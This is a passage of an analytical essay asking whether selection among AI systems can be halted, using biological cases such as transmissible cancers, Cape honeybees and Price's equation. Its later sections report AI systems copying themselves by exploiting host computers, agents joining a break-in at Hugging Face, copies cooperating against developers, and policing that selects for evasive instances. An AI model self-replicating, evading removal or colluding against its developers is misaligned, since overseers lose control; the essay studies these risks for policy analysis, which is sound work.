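Evolution has not eliminated cancer, partly because stronger defences use energy and interfere with other functions. Selection among bodies also acts only through lost offspring, so it does little to prevent tumours that kill animals after they finish breeding. In two surveys that Compton and colleagues cite, about 41% of Asian elephants had tumours, though malignant ones were much rarer. According to *When Do Tumours Develop?*, abnormal growths eventually appear in every animal. A body's controls therefore keep most of these growths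 small for long enough that the body can reproduce, but don't stop them from appearing.

### Cells that outlive their bodies

To outlive its host, a cancer has to reach another body and avoid rejection by that body's immune system. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* lists fourteen cancers in the wild that have done so: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and eleven in bivalves such as clams. The true number is probably higher.

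The dog cancer spreads through mating. It began in the cells of one dog, about 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, or about 11,000 years ago according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*. Its cells have taken up mitochondria from host dogs at least five times. The tumour usually disappears after three to nine months without killing the dog, which probably helps explain how the cancer and dogs have coexisted for so long.

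Tasmanian devils, which are meat-eating marsupials, spread two contagious cancers when they bite one another's faces. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* uses genome sequences to date the first to 1986 and the second to 2011. The first spread for about a decade before anyone saw a diseased devil. It has reduced local populations by up to 80%, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*. Devils now seem to be adapting to it, and *Tracing the rise of malignant cell lines* reports that recent studies consider extinction unlikely. But the appearance of a second cancer within 25 years suggests that the species is especially vulnerable.

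In bivalves, the cancer cells travel through the water. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* describes a fatal, leukaemia-like lineage whose cells can survive in seawater for days or weeks. This type of cancer has affected up to 95% of the clams in some populations in the autumn.

These transmissible cancers are the clearest examples of suppression failing altogether, because the cells have become single-celled parasites that reproduce for themselves. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey 2026) points out that they are Darwinian populations of their own. Fourteen cases is very few among all animal species, and much of the reason is that immune systems reject foreign tissue. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* suggests that low genetic diversity may have weakened that barrier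 in devils and in the ancestral dogs.

### Workers and genes that get past the police

Among insects, the Cape honeybee of southern South Africa has a similar escape. A Cape worker's unfertilised egg develops into a female nearly identical to her mother, whereas in other honeybees it develops into a male. This removes much of the reason for workers to police one another by eating each other's eggs. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness is 0.3 both to a nestmate's near-copy and to a new daughter of the queen, so replacing the nestmate's egg with the queen's would not give her a closer relative.

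In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape honeybees north into the range of another subspecies, and one worker's descendants began to spread through that subspecies' colonies. The host workers would benefit from destroying the strangers' eggs but fail to recognise them. The intruders lay eggs and do little work. The host queen usually dies, the colony dwindles and the parasites move on to another. The lineage has destroyed tens of thousands of managed colonies. Beekeepers probably helped it spread by keeping hives close together and transporting them. In their native range, Cape honeybees mostly live in working colonies with a queen.

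Driving genes also persist. In house mice, a block of genes called the *t* haplotype gets into 90% or more of a male carrier's offspring, and mice that inherit two copies usually die as embryos or, if male, are sterile. A calculation for the lethal kind shows how it survives. Suppose a share *H* of adults carry one copy, males pass it to a share *k* of their offspring and females to half of theirs. With random mating, the carriers' share stops changing when

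*H* = 1 − √(1/*k* − 1).

If *k* is 0.9, the driver's frequency is stable when two thirds of adults are carriers. Then 60% of sperm and a third of eggs carry the driver, so one embryo in five gets two copies and dies, which exactly offsets the driver's advantage. Wild mice carry the *t* haplotype less often than this, and biologists still debate why, but it has probably lasted for more than a million years.

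*Segregation Distorter*, the sperm-killing group of genes in fruit flies, remains in most wild populations at a frequency of a few per cent, although suppressors are widespread. The poison-and-antidote drivers of fission yeast belong to a gene family more than 100 million years old. Its members mutate quickly, and old antidotes do not work against new poisons. Suppression has kept these drivers from ruining their species without eliminating them.

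### How often groups formed, and how often they came apart

Successful transitions are rare, and dates for the oldest ones are uncertain. The dates in the table are minimum or approximate ages of surviving lineages.

| Larger unit | Independent origins | Age | Known returns to separate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with a nucleus and mitochondria | One | At least 1.6 billion years | None |
| Complex multicellular bodies | At least seven | Animals: roughly 600 million years | Yeasts from multicellular fungi; transmissible cancers |
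| Insect colonies with workers | At least eight in bees, wasps and ants, plus termites and a few others | Ants and termites: more than 100 million years | About a dozen in sweat bees |

Life began at least 3.5 billion years ago, so simple cells existed for well over a billion years before the oldest known cells with a nucleus. Insects existed for more than 200 million years before the first known colonies. These delays don't measure how hard it is to restrain competition, because the evolution of large bodies may also have depended on enough oxygen or on genes that could control development. In the laboratory, clusters of yeast cells evolved within weeks.

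Yeast may have had a head start toward multicellularity, however, because baker's yeast descends from fungi that grew as multicellular threads. Its ancestors later became single-celled, which shows that multicellularity can reverse when single cells do better. Sweat bees evolved colonies with workers only two or three times but have returned to solitary nesting about a dozen times. Leaving a colony is easy for them because a female who could become a worker can often still mate and found a nest.

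Reversal seems to become much harder once the parts specialise. Biologists know of no insect that went back to solitary life after its queens and workers had evolved distinct bodies. Some ants have lost their workers, but they live as parasites in the colonies of other ants. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the nucleus, and mitochondria cannot live alone. In these cases the parts stay together both because they can no longer separate and because something suppresses competition among them.

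### The attempts that left no trace

The lineages in the table all have living descendants, which makes them a biased sample. Early groups of cells were small and soft, so one destroyed by cheats would usually leave neither descendants nor fossils. Biologists therefore have a rough count of the transitions that succeeded but no count of those that began. Seven successes would be a 70% success rate if ten lineages had begun evolving complex bodies, but less than one in a million if ten million had, and the surviving lineages would look the same in both cases.

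Some possible failures have left traces. Rocks in Gabon about 2.1 billion years old contain structures several centimetres across that may be the remains of large colonies with no known descendants, though some geologists doubt that they were ever alive. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that a driving Y chromosome could spread through a population, producing more and more males, until there were too few females to sustain it. The driver disappears when the population dies out, so a survey of living species will tend to miss the most destructive drivers and find the mild or well-suppressed ones.

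Laboratory experiments do record the failures. Every line in the first trial with *Pseudomonas* mats died out, and most lines failed in each round of the main experiment. These results come from one species on a timetable the experimenters chose, so we can't use them to estimate how many failures occurred in nature. They do show that many failures can accompany a few successes.

However many attempts failed, bodies and colonies are still counterexamples to the claim that competition among parts always defeats suppression, and their lineages have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. But the survivorship objection does rule out inferring from them that suppression is likely to succeed in a new case. That inference would require a success rate among comparable attempts, which the biological record doesn't contain.

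Animals have suppressed selection among their cells for hundreds of millions of years, but only through a succession of bodies that each did so for one lifetime. A bowhead whale can live for about two centuries, and some trees live for several thousand years, helped by rigid cell walls that stop tumour cells from travelling. Animal lineages last far longer because each generation starts again from one cell and leaves most of the previous body's mutations behind.

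### Why it matters that there are many bodies

A defender of the transitions argument can reply that these failures are local, because other bodies and colonies survive, reproduce and replace the ones that fail. This holds for animal bodies and insect colonies, but it depends on how many wholes there are and whether they fail separately.

Suppose each whole has a 1% chance of breaking down in any century. A single whole then has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. If there are a hundred wholes that fail independently, and the survivors refill the vacant places every century, the population ends only if all hundred fail in the same century. The chance of that is one in 10²⁰⁰ per century. Even ten wholes that each had a 50% chance of failing per century would all fail together only about once in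 a thousand centuries.

Whether the wholes fail independently matters as much as how many there are. If something strikes all of them at once, on average once in 10,000 years, a hundred wholes last no longer than one. Transmissible cancers and Cape honeybees spread from whole to whole, so one failure causes others. Genetic similarity protects a body from competition among its cells, but similarity between bodies helps cancer spread, because a cancer that gets past one immune system can get past others like it. Tasmanian devils spread one such cancer by biting, so conservationists keep separate populations that it can't reach, which restores some independence.

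A singleton has no others to replace it, so it would need a breakdown rate below about 0.7% per century to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years. The rate would have to be below about 0.007% per century for an even chance of lasting a million years. Animals have never needed rates this low within one body, because the next generation replaces the bodies that fail.

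## Did selection end in these cases, or move to a higher level?

When a body dies of cancer, the offspring of other bodies take its place, and this replacement is itself natural selection. Defenders of the futility claim can therefore object that evolution never stopped selection and only moved it from cells to bodies, from insects to colonies and from genes to genomes. On their view, suppressing competition among AI systems would only move selection to the companies or countries that run them.

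### Selection between groups and within them

In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price worked out how to split an evolutionary change into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. Take groups of equal size whose members are either restrained or grabbing. Let *p* be the share of restrained members in a group, *p*′ their share among the group's offspring, and *W* the group's offspring per member. Across the whole population, the share of restrained members changes by

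Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) / *W̄* + E[*W*(*p*′ − *p*)] / *W̄*.

The covariance in the first term is positive if groups with more restrained members leave more offspring. The second term is the average change within groups, weighted by the number of offspring each group leaves. The two terms can have opposite signs, as in an example with two groups of ten.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained members | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
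| Offspring of each restrained member | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Offspring of each grabbing member | 3 | 1.125 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 20, of which 14 restrained | 10, of which 1 restrained |
| Share of restrained members, before and after | 80%, then 70% | 20%, then 10% |

Grabbers leave more offspring than restrained members in both groups, so the share of restrained members falls by ten percentage points in each, and the second term is −0.1. But group A leaves twice as many offspring as group B. If the make-up of each group had stayed the same, 16 of A's offspring and 2 of B's would have been restrained, which is 60% of the total, up from 50%. The first term is therefore +0.1. The two terms cancel, and 15 of the 30 offspring are restrained, the same share as before.

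Now suppose that members police one another so well that the share of restrained members falls by only one percentage point in each group, while A still leaves twice as many offspring as B. The second term shrinks to −0.01, the first stays at +0.1, and the overall share of restrained members rises to 59%. A major transition likewise shrinks the within-group term and leaves the between-group term in place.

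A single-cell bottleneck can even enlarge the between-group part of selection. If every new group starts from one member drawn from a population that is half restrained, half the groups are entirely restrained and half entirely grabbing. Members of the same group don't differ, so there is no selection within groups. If output depends linearly on the share of restrained members, as in the table, a restrained group leaves 2⅓ offspring per member and a grabbing group ⅔. The share of restrained members then rises from 50% to 78% in one generation, so the between-group part is 0.28, up from 0.1.

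The equation only divides the total change into parts, so a large first term doesn't prove that group life made a difference. If tall people had more children wherever they lived, villages with many tall people would grow faster, and some of the change would appear in the equation as selection between villages. Okasha similarly warns that explanations based on kinship and on groups can be mathematically equivalent without describing the causes equally well. In bodies and insect colonies, though, the groups clearly do matter. For example, a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through its body's eggs or sperm.

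### How far the parts stop evolving

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith calls what happens to the parts de-Darwinization, and he treats it as a matter of degree. He compares populations on several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much the members vary, how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's, and how far differences in reproduction depend on what the members are like rather than on luck or position. Free-living bacteria score high on all of these. A population de-Darwinizes when it evolves towards lower scores.

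The cells of an animal compete with one another much less than their single-celled ancestors did, and the biggest difference in their reproductive prospects comes from their position in the body. A cell in the germ line may have descendants a million years from now, while a skin cell with the same genes will have none after the body dies.

The cells still vary, however. Most copying errors in a human body must occur outside the germ line, because most cell divisions do, and the cell lineages diverge further the longer the body lives. An old oak has branches that separated hundreds of years ago, and each branch makes its own pollen and ovules. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* describes the branches as separate evolutionary lineages. An oak's cells are therefore less de-Darwinized than an animal's.

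Bodies use selection among their own cells as well as suppressing it. During an infection, certain immune cells mutate the genes for their antibodies at a high rate, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply. The body confines this selection to one cell type and one task, and a cell that escapes the controls can give rise to a lymphoma.

As the parts lost their independence, the wholes began to compete with one another. Okasha argues that in a transition the status of organism moves from the parts to the whole, though it can stop partway, as it may have done in honeybee colonies. Participants in older debates about the level at which selection acts took the levels for granted, whereas researchers who study the transitions try to explain where the levels came from. Evolution added them, so there could be no selection among bodies, for example, until bodies had evolved.

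Selection did not end in any of the five joinings. It weakened among the parts, to different degrees, and began among the wholes. Selection among the wholes also kept changing the parts. For example, the bowhead whale's cells repair DNA unusually accurately, presumably because whales whose cells did this well lived longer and left more calves. Cells' traits can evolve without competition among the cells of one body, because bodies pass the cells' genes to their offspring.

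Halting selection among AI systems within companies could still leave selection among the companies. Suppose each of a hundred companies settled on one AI model and stopped breeding variants of it, but the companies kept competing. If better models made companies more successful, the winners' models would spread, through growth or imitation, and the losers' models would disappear. AI systems would keep evolving even with no selection among them inside any company.

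### Fisher's theorem at two levels

In these cases, a bottleneck reduces variety within groups and increases it between them, so the accelerationists' inference from Fisher's theorem, that rules which narrow variety slow adaptation, needs correcting. If half the members of a population are restrained and groups start from founders drawn at random, the total variance in the trait is always 0.25, and the number of founders determines how much of it lies within groups and how much between them.

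| Founders per group | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Fisher's theorem applies to groups as well as to their members. In the two-group example, average output is 1.5 offspring per member and the variance between groups is 0.25. If groups passed on their make-up unchanged, average output would rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, in one generation. With a bottleneck, the outputs are 2⅓ and ⅔, the variance is about 0.69, and the rise is about 0.46. Groups with one founder also come much closer to passing on their make-up unchanged. A rule that removes variation within groups can therefore speed up adaptation among groups.

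The simple form of the theorem also assumes that each type leaves a fixed number of copies, however common the other types are. That assumption fails when members compete by taking from one another. In Frank's model of groups of four strangers without policing, a population that starts with a competitiveness of 0.5 produces half of its maximum output. Selection acts on the variation in competitiveness and raises the average to 0.75, so output falls to a quarter of the maximum and average fitness halves.

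Neither point applies to a worldwide regime, because it leaves no variety between groups to make up for the variety it removes within them. If such a regime made every AI system identical and kept it so, the theorem would predict that selection would stop improving them. The accelerationists would see that as a drawback of a halt, but it is no reason to think a halt impossible.

### If companies and countries are the new bodies

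*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* already describes selection among wholes. In it, "meta-organisms" such as companies and states compete within a larger "meta-meta-organism", civilisation. A footnote applies the idea to network states, communities that would organise online and then govern themselves. Many of them, each with different rules, would compete for members and capital until several workable models emerged.

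An accelerationist who thinks this way can accept everything biologists have found about bodies and colonies. On this view, companies and countries may well control their AI systems for the same reason that bodies control their cells. Competition will continue among them, and those that control their systems well will outcompete those that do it badly.

But accepting the biology means giving up some of the Notes' advice. They call for freedom to experiment and for variety in every variable of the meta-organisms. Animals do not allow such variety among their cells, and those that came closest to allowing it would have had more cancer. Whether a company gains from having its AI systems compete in-house depends on whether the contest improves them or only divides up a fixed pool of computing power and customers. A general law favouring variety can't settle that. The accelerationist case is left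 with a forecast that competition will continue among the largest units, whatever happens inside them.

A lasting halt to selection therefore requires stopping it among the largest units too. Competition among them would end if there were only one.

### One regime with no rivals

The competitive version of the futility claim would not apply to a worldwide regime. But such a regime would also lack the selection between groups that built bodies and colonies. With only one group, the between-group covariance in Price's equation is zero, so the first term vanishes and only selection within the group is left.

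Frank's policing model shows what follows. Policing spreads there because it raises a group's output. With one group, every member gets the same output, police and shirkers alike, so output multiplies everyone's fitness equally and drops out of the comparison. For two equally competitive members, *i* and *j*, all that remains is

*w*ᵢ / *w*ⱼ = (1 − *ca*ᵢ) / (1 − *ca*ⱼ),

where *c* is the cost of policing and *a* is how much each member invests in it. Whoever invests less has more offspring, at any cost above zero.

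Suppose 99% of the members invest 0.5 in policing and lose 0.1 of their vigour per unit invested, or 5% in total, while 1% invest nothing. The shirkers leave about 5% more offspring in each generation and make up half the population after about 90 generations. Among many groups of four strangers, with the same small loss per unit, policing would have risen until it was complete. In the single group, competitiveness also rises as policing fades, because a more competitive member still gets a larger share and selection does not protect the group's output. In the model, this continues until the group produces nothing.

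Suppressor genes and egg-eating workers also depend on there being many organisms or colonies, though they may look like exceptions because they can spread even if their genome or colony does no better than others. A suppressor gene spreads because its carriers leave more offspring than other organisms do, and a honeybee worker gains from rearing her brothers because they can mate with queens from other colonies.

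A worldwide regime would also differ from a body in a more basic way, because it could not reproduce as the new wholes in major transitions do. It could only persist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett admired Godfrey-Smith's book but complained in a 2011 review that Godfrey-Smith had paid too little attention to the gradual difference between spreading by copying and merely lasting. That difference is large here. A regime might last a thousand years by luck, and it would leave no varied descendants among which its better features could become more common.

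The record of transitions also doesn't suggest that the world is becoming one such unit. The biologist Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans may have stalled partway through a transition from individuals to groups. Okasha is cautious about this. He argues that partial cooperation may be a stable end point, and most bacterial lineages have never joined anything larger.

### Halting one kind of competition

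A defender of the transitions argument can reply that this standard is too strict. The aim is to stop selection among AI systems, which doesn't require ending competition among companies, countries or people.

Let *x* be some trait of the AI system that a company uses, and *W* the company's success, with mean *W̄*. By Price's equation, selection between companies changes the average of *x* by Cov(*W*, *x*)/*W̄*. If every company uses the same system, *x* doesn't vary and the covariance is zero, however much the companies differ in other ways. They can then compete on price, service and design without selecting among AI systems.

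Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, the table that assigns an amino acid to each three-letter word of DNA, though a few lineages have slightly different versions. The code has hardly changed in more than three billion years of competition among organisms, probably because a change would alter a great many proteins at once and kill the organism. It has therefore stayed nearly fixed without any mechanism to police departures from it.

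An AI standard would not have that protection. A company that altered its system might do better than the others, and its success would restore the covariance. Keeping the systems identical would require enforcement that reached every company in every country. A worldwide regime would therefore still be needed, but the reply reduces what it has to control. That is a gain, because a regime with a single rule to enforce needs less power and information than one that governs everything.

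### Modifying what selection rewards

In *The future of human evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that evolution leads to good outcomes. In some of his scenarios, unregulated evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy to control evolution could prevent this. Such a policy would require a singleton, which could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship.

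Bostrom agrees with the futility claim that competition, left alone, decides what survives. Under his remedy, selection would continue, but the singleton would modify the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits leave more copies. Suppose one kind of AI system leaves 1.2 copies for every copy left by another. If a regulator removed one in six of the first kind's copies, neither kind would gain on the other. With a higher removal rate, the second kind would gain on the first.

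This kind of control is less demanding than a complete halt because variation and copying can continue. It is also easier to evade, since selection would now favour any system that only looked like the protected kind. In Frank's model, policing at a cost of 0.5 doubles the effort members put into evading it. The regulator would have to keep finding new ways to detect evasion, and competition with other regulators would not help it improve.

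### Maintaining a regime that nobody selected

Bodies needed selection among groups of cells to evolve because evolution has no foresight. People can write a rule, see that it fails and change it without waiting for many societies to collapse. They have also deliberately ended selection in a Darwinian population. Vaccination and case tracing had eliminated smallpox in the wild by 1977, which ended competition among its strains without any selection among rival worlds. But nobody profited from keeping smallpox in circulation, whereas AI systems make money for the companies that run them.

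Design can also avoid Frank's single-group result, in which policing fades because members who police do worse than those who don't. A government can pay its police out of a tax on everyone. The tax falls on all members equally, so, like the group's shared output, it doesn't change their relative success, and shirkers gain no advantage over police. The tax needs enforcing too, but paid police can do that. The regime then depends on whether the people or machines in charge keep the goal of enforcing the rule, and they can lose that goal without any selection among them.

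*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could solve this problem. It claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people now do, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values perfectly, far into the future. AGI would also make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Such an institution could protect a rule against selection among AI systems.

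The first half of the claim rests on digital storage. Genes mutate, and the cells in a body become genetically different, but a computer can compare copies of a file and repair any that differ. If a given digit has a one in a million chance of being corrupted in one copy each year, then with three copies, a yearly check and a majority vote, the digit is lost only if two copies of it fail in the same year, which happens about three times in a trillion. More copies or more frequent checks reduce the chance further. This works like a bottleneck that can restart from the original at any time, and it removes almost all accidental variation. Someone with access could still change all the copies on purpose.

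Finnveden and colleagues list things that have ended stable institutions in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. A worldwide regime would face no foreign intervention, and AI officials would not age, but new technology and new ideas are harder to exclude. If an AI system's values are not stored separately from its other abilities, a system that keeps learning in order to recognise new ways of breaking the rule might also change its values. A system that never learns would keep its values but gradually become worse at enforcing them.

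How long a single regime can last depends heavily on whether its risk of breakdown falls over time. At a constant 1% risk per century, it has almost no chance of lasting 100,000 years. But if the risk starts at 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the regime has about an 81% chance of never breaking down. In their lock-in argument, Finnveden and colleagues in effect claim that AI would let the risk fall almost to zero. They conclude that this kind of stability would be feasible, and they discuss separately whether anyone will build such institutions and whether doing so would be good.

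The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has argued that a world government might decay because it would have no rivals to replace it. Old and complicated systems, such as large software programs and legal codes, tend to become rigid because each new part has to fit the existing parts, and other parts come to depend on it. Today, younger firms and states replace the ones that become too rigid, and organisms avoid the problem by starting each generation from a single cell.

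Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* notes that Overcoming Bias criticised an earlier argument for lock-in. The post calls that discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and says it was supported only by informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report. Riedel and two others wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which makes the case in much more detail.

Error correction does not answer Hanson's argument, because even perfectly copied software becomes hard to maintain as its surroundings change and programmers add to it. His mechanism also resembles the way birds have repeatedly lost the ability to fly after settling on islands without predators. Wings take a lot of energy to grow, and the birds no longer needed them to escape being eaten. Many of these species died out when people brought rats and cats. A completely successful enforcement agency would be in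 a similar position, because after a century without violations its budget would look like waste.

Still, a regime without rivals can survive a good deal of decay. A slow, wasteful company fails because its customers can go elsewhere, and a weak state may fall to its neighbours. A world government would face neither threat, so it could be inefficient for a very long time and still enforce one rule, as long as the decay did not reach the part that does the enforcing. It could also create some of the missing competitive pressure by paying one team to try to break the rule and another to catch them, or by letting regions test different methods of enforcement and copying the best. Comparing methods is a kind of selection, and the regime would have to confine it as carefully as a body confines the competition among its immune cells.

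## Do AI systems meet the conditions under which competition was suppressed?

The transitions argument applies to AI only if AI systems and the people who build them are enough like genes, cells and insects for competition among them to be suppressed in a similar way. In the biological cases, it helped that members of a group were alike, many groups competed, policing took little effort, something outside the members controlled their reproduction, and there was plenty of time. AI systems in late 2026 meet some of these conditions better than cells did. Copies of one model are more alike than the cells of a body, and developers still control most of the copying. But only a few developers build the most capable models, and each builds its own.

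### Whether AI systems already evolve

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that Lewontin's conditions are enough to establish that natural selection will act on AI systems, and that the only question is how much. He had in mind many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting in the world, and compared them to an invasive species. Most earlier accounts of AI risk had focused on a single powerful system inside a leading laboratory.

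The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions without producing selfish members. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that a population becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of its evolution. People choose which AI systems to copy and mostly want obedient ones, so Boudry and Friederich compare the process to domestication. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger to human societies.

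In April 2026, Szathmáry, who co-wrote the 1995 book on the major transitions, published *Evolvable AI* with the virus biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which success at spreading decides what survives and control erodes. Tierra, a computer experiment with digital organisms, shows how an ecosystem scenario can develop. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and they evolved parasites and then parasites of those parasites.

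Müller and his co-authors think AI research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the tests, which consist of software bugs to fix and coding challenges. Performance on those tests largely decides which agents have offspring, and none of the agents reproduces outside the laboratory. He is right about this example, because people still set the breeder's goals even though the system automates the breeder's work.

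However, Boudry accepts that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for selection just as blind evolution does. His argument gives a reason to expect less selfish AI systems, but it doesn't show that selection among them has stopped or will stop. The difference between breeding and blind evolution matters for the futility claim because it determines what stopping selection would involve. Breeding would end if everyone who breeds AI systems decided to stop. Once systems spread by themselves, people would have to eradicate them, and Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

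### Who controls the copying

A honeybee larva in an ordinary cell cannot become a queen because adult workers control its food. Most AI models depend on people in a similar way, since they run on computers that people own. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that people also decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy. Outside control of reproduction is the condition that AI systems currently meet best. Rules about who may run and copy models could play the same role as ecological scaffolding, in which the environment imposes a life cycle on cells that have not evolved one.

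This control already has gaps. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify the model. Müller and his co-authors argue that many different people and firms then shape what succeeds, so the situation is more like an ecology than a farm. Even if a developer selects for docility, platforms that later use the model may select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers may select for the ability to do damage.

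Boudry answers that having many breeders has been normal throughout history. Thousands of people, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without any central programme. He thinks diverse preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. An AI system that someone breeds for an attack may do harm, but the purpose is human, as when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

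That is a reasonable answer to the fear of selfish AI, but it makes selection look harder to stop. A few companies could stop it with a few decisions if they held all the weights. But if thousands of people hold copies of published weights, each of them would have to stop, and the developer can't recall the files.

A second gap would open if AI systems could copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that some already have in experiments, in one study without explicit prompting and in another by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say this ability did not come from evolution but makes a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying once is far from sustaining a population, which would also require the systems to keep finding computers, avoid removal and pass on useful differences.

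Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one version to the next;
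- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- which pressures decide what succeeds, such as test scores, market performance or evading controls;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The first four correspond closely to Lewontin's requirements, and the fifth determines how far the system could spread. Selection stops if any of Lewontin's requirements is missing. A regulator could therefore allow an AI system to modify itself as long as it can't make copies, or allow copying as long as every copy is identical.

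Rana and Singh would make release decisions depend on explicit limits. They would forbid systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to use revocable variants, record each system's ancestry and pass shutdown tests set in advance. These limits would make policing more practical for developers who accept them, but not for attackers or hobbyists with published weights, who don't have to keep ancestry records.

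### Copies of one model, and models from rival developers

Copying a file of weights reproduces it exactly, so copies of one model begin with a relatedness of 1, and selection has no differences to act on while they stay the same. But they may change. Rana and Singh describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run and can also update the underlying model. If such changes pass to later copies, lineages can diverge inside one company as cell lineages do in an old oak, although the company, unlike the oak, can go back to the original file.

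Identical weights also don't guarantee cooperation. Copies of an AI model lack the long history of selection among bodies that made cells restrain themselves. Two copies may bargain against each other for rival firms, and copies that cooperate may do so against their developer's wishes. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents in a test at OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

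Because copies of a model are alike, they also share any flaw in its weights from the start. A cancer, by contrast, usually begins with one mutant cell among trillions, and the rest of the body can act against it. Other copies of a model might not recognise a flaw they share, much as workers of another honeybee subspecies fail to recognise a Cape honeybee's eggs. Many kinds of detection rely on a difference between police and offender, and that difference would be missing if a developer used copies of a model to police other copies of it.

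Models from rival developers are far less alike. Suppose five equally sized developers, each with its own model, compete for a fixed pool of customers and computing power. Each developer makes up a fifth of the group, so relatedness by Frank's measure is 0.2. Under his formula, competitiveness is then 0.8 and the group's output is a fifth of what it could be. Policing would be worthwhile at any cost below 0.8. This looks like the ideal case for mutual policing, since the members have a lot to gain from it.

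But Frank's result requires many competing groups, and there is only one world market for AI, so the developers would have to agree to police one another because they foresee the benefit. The figures also assume a fixed pool, which accelerationists would dispute.

### Too few groups for trial and error

Bodies and colonies evolved through a process that discarded enormous numbers of failures. Even in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, roughly 750 lines failed over ten rounds, and the genetic switch evolved in only one line. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If a good way of restraining AI systems had to come from selection among these companies, most of them would have to fail first, and some of those failures might harm everyone.

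Selection among companies also has to favour well-behaved AI systems, and Boudry argues that it does. He says companies, regulators and customers all press for helpful and obedient systems, and cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. If customers leave companies whose AI systems misbehave, well-behaved models will spread, just as honeybee colonies with good policing do well. This could make AI systems more controllable, but it would not favour a halt, because customers also pay for better AI and would leave a company that stopped developing new versions.

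AI systems have also gone through few generations. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, and estimate that it lasts three months to a year. At that rate, AI models pass through 10 to 40 generations in a decade. The cheats in the slime mould experiment needed about 290 generations to spread through most of the lines, which would take AI models at least 70 years. These comparisons apply only while selection happens through developers' release cycles. Software that copied itself could have far shorter generations.

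People can design a restraint instead of waiting for one to evolve, for example by requiring that models run only on registered computers. This foresight is the strongest reason to think the small number of groups may not matter.

But foresight can also speed up the evolution of the systems being restrained. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that AI systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Unlike a bacterium facing a new antibiotic, an AI system that can write code might be able to study the software meant to contain it. People would still have an advantage if they controlled the computers, but they couldn't count on being the only side that plans ahead.

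### Policing that selects for evasion

Müller and his co-authors challenge a halt most directly by arguing that any imperfect control favours the variants best at getting around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million AI instances are spreading on their own, and 100 of them have a trait that lets them escape removal half the time. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary instances. About 1,000 ordinary instances and 50 evasive ones survive, so the evasive share rises from 0.01% to almost 5%. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions and the clean-up is repeated, about 950 ordinary instances and 24,000 evasive ones survive. The second clean-up leaves over 20 times as many survivors as the first, and 96% of them are evasive.

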